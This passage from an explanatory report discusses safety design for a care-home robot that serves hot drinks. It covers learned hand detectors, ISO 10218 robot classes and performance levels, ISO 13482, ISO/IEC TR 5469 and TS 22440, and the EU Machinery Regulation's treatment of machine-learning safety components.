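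The design could still give the care-home robot an additional layer of protection. A learned detector over the table might stop the arm before it touches a hand, whereas the force limit only prevents a hard push. But until someone measures how often the detector misses hands, the designers can't use it to justify a higher force limit.

### Standards and law

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets the required level by the class of robot. According to Hartmann and colleagues, an arm belongs to class I if it weighs no more than 10 kilograms, pushes with no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Safety functions must meet level b on class I robots and level d on all other industrial robots. The previous edition required level d for all industrial robots.

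The care-home arm moves at exactly 250 millimetres per second, so a light version might qualify for class I. That would be a poor reason to accept level b for protection against scalds, because the class limits describe how hard and fast a robot can hit someone, and a weak, slow arm can still pour hot tea on them.

The earlier edition also required a "category 3" structure, in which no single fault disables the safety function. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA, reports that this structure is no longer mandatory if the dangerous-failure rate is low enough. A single-channel function may therefore be acceptable. For the wrist sensor, the designers would do better to keep the older requirement, since one drifting sensor could otherwise let every full mug through.

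ISO 10218 doesn't cover this robot, whatever its class. The scope of part 1 excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025), and the scope of part 2 excludes the "healthcare of a person" (ISO, 2025). Mobile bases are another difficulty. Hartmann and colleagues find that the new definitions include robots on mobile platforms, but they also list mobile platforms among the exclusions. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, is a closer fit. The makers can still borrow methods from ISO 10218, such as measuring contact forces and protecting safety settings against unauthorised changes. The planner should not be able to change the scanner's fields or the weight limit.

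In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that gives guidance on learned components but sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI outside the function that can still affect it, for example by making it intervene more often. The detector of Huang and colleagues is in the first group, and under the placement rule, the care-home robot's scene description belongs in the second. The report also sorts AI into three classes: AI that developers can handle with existing safety standards, AI that needs extra methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known.

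ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor that sets requirements, was still in draft in 2025. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. A maker who wants to put a learned detector inside a safety function should check whether ISO has published it since, and shouldn't claim conformity with a draft.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and of such systems built into a machine, even if the manufacturer follows a European standard. The regulation also forbids changes to the limits of a safety function that could create a hazard, including changes that the machine makes while learning.

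The scope of "self-evolving" is open to argument. It clearly covers a detector that keeps learning in the care home. It might exclude a network trained before delivery and never changed afterwards, although that network's behaviour also comes from machine learning. A maker with a fixed network inside a safety function should get an answer from an assessment body early in the design. A robot whose safety functions consist of a laser scanner, a force limit and a weight threshold avoids the question, because none of them uses machine learning.
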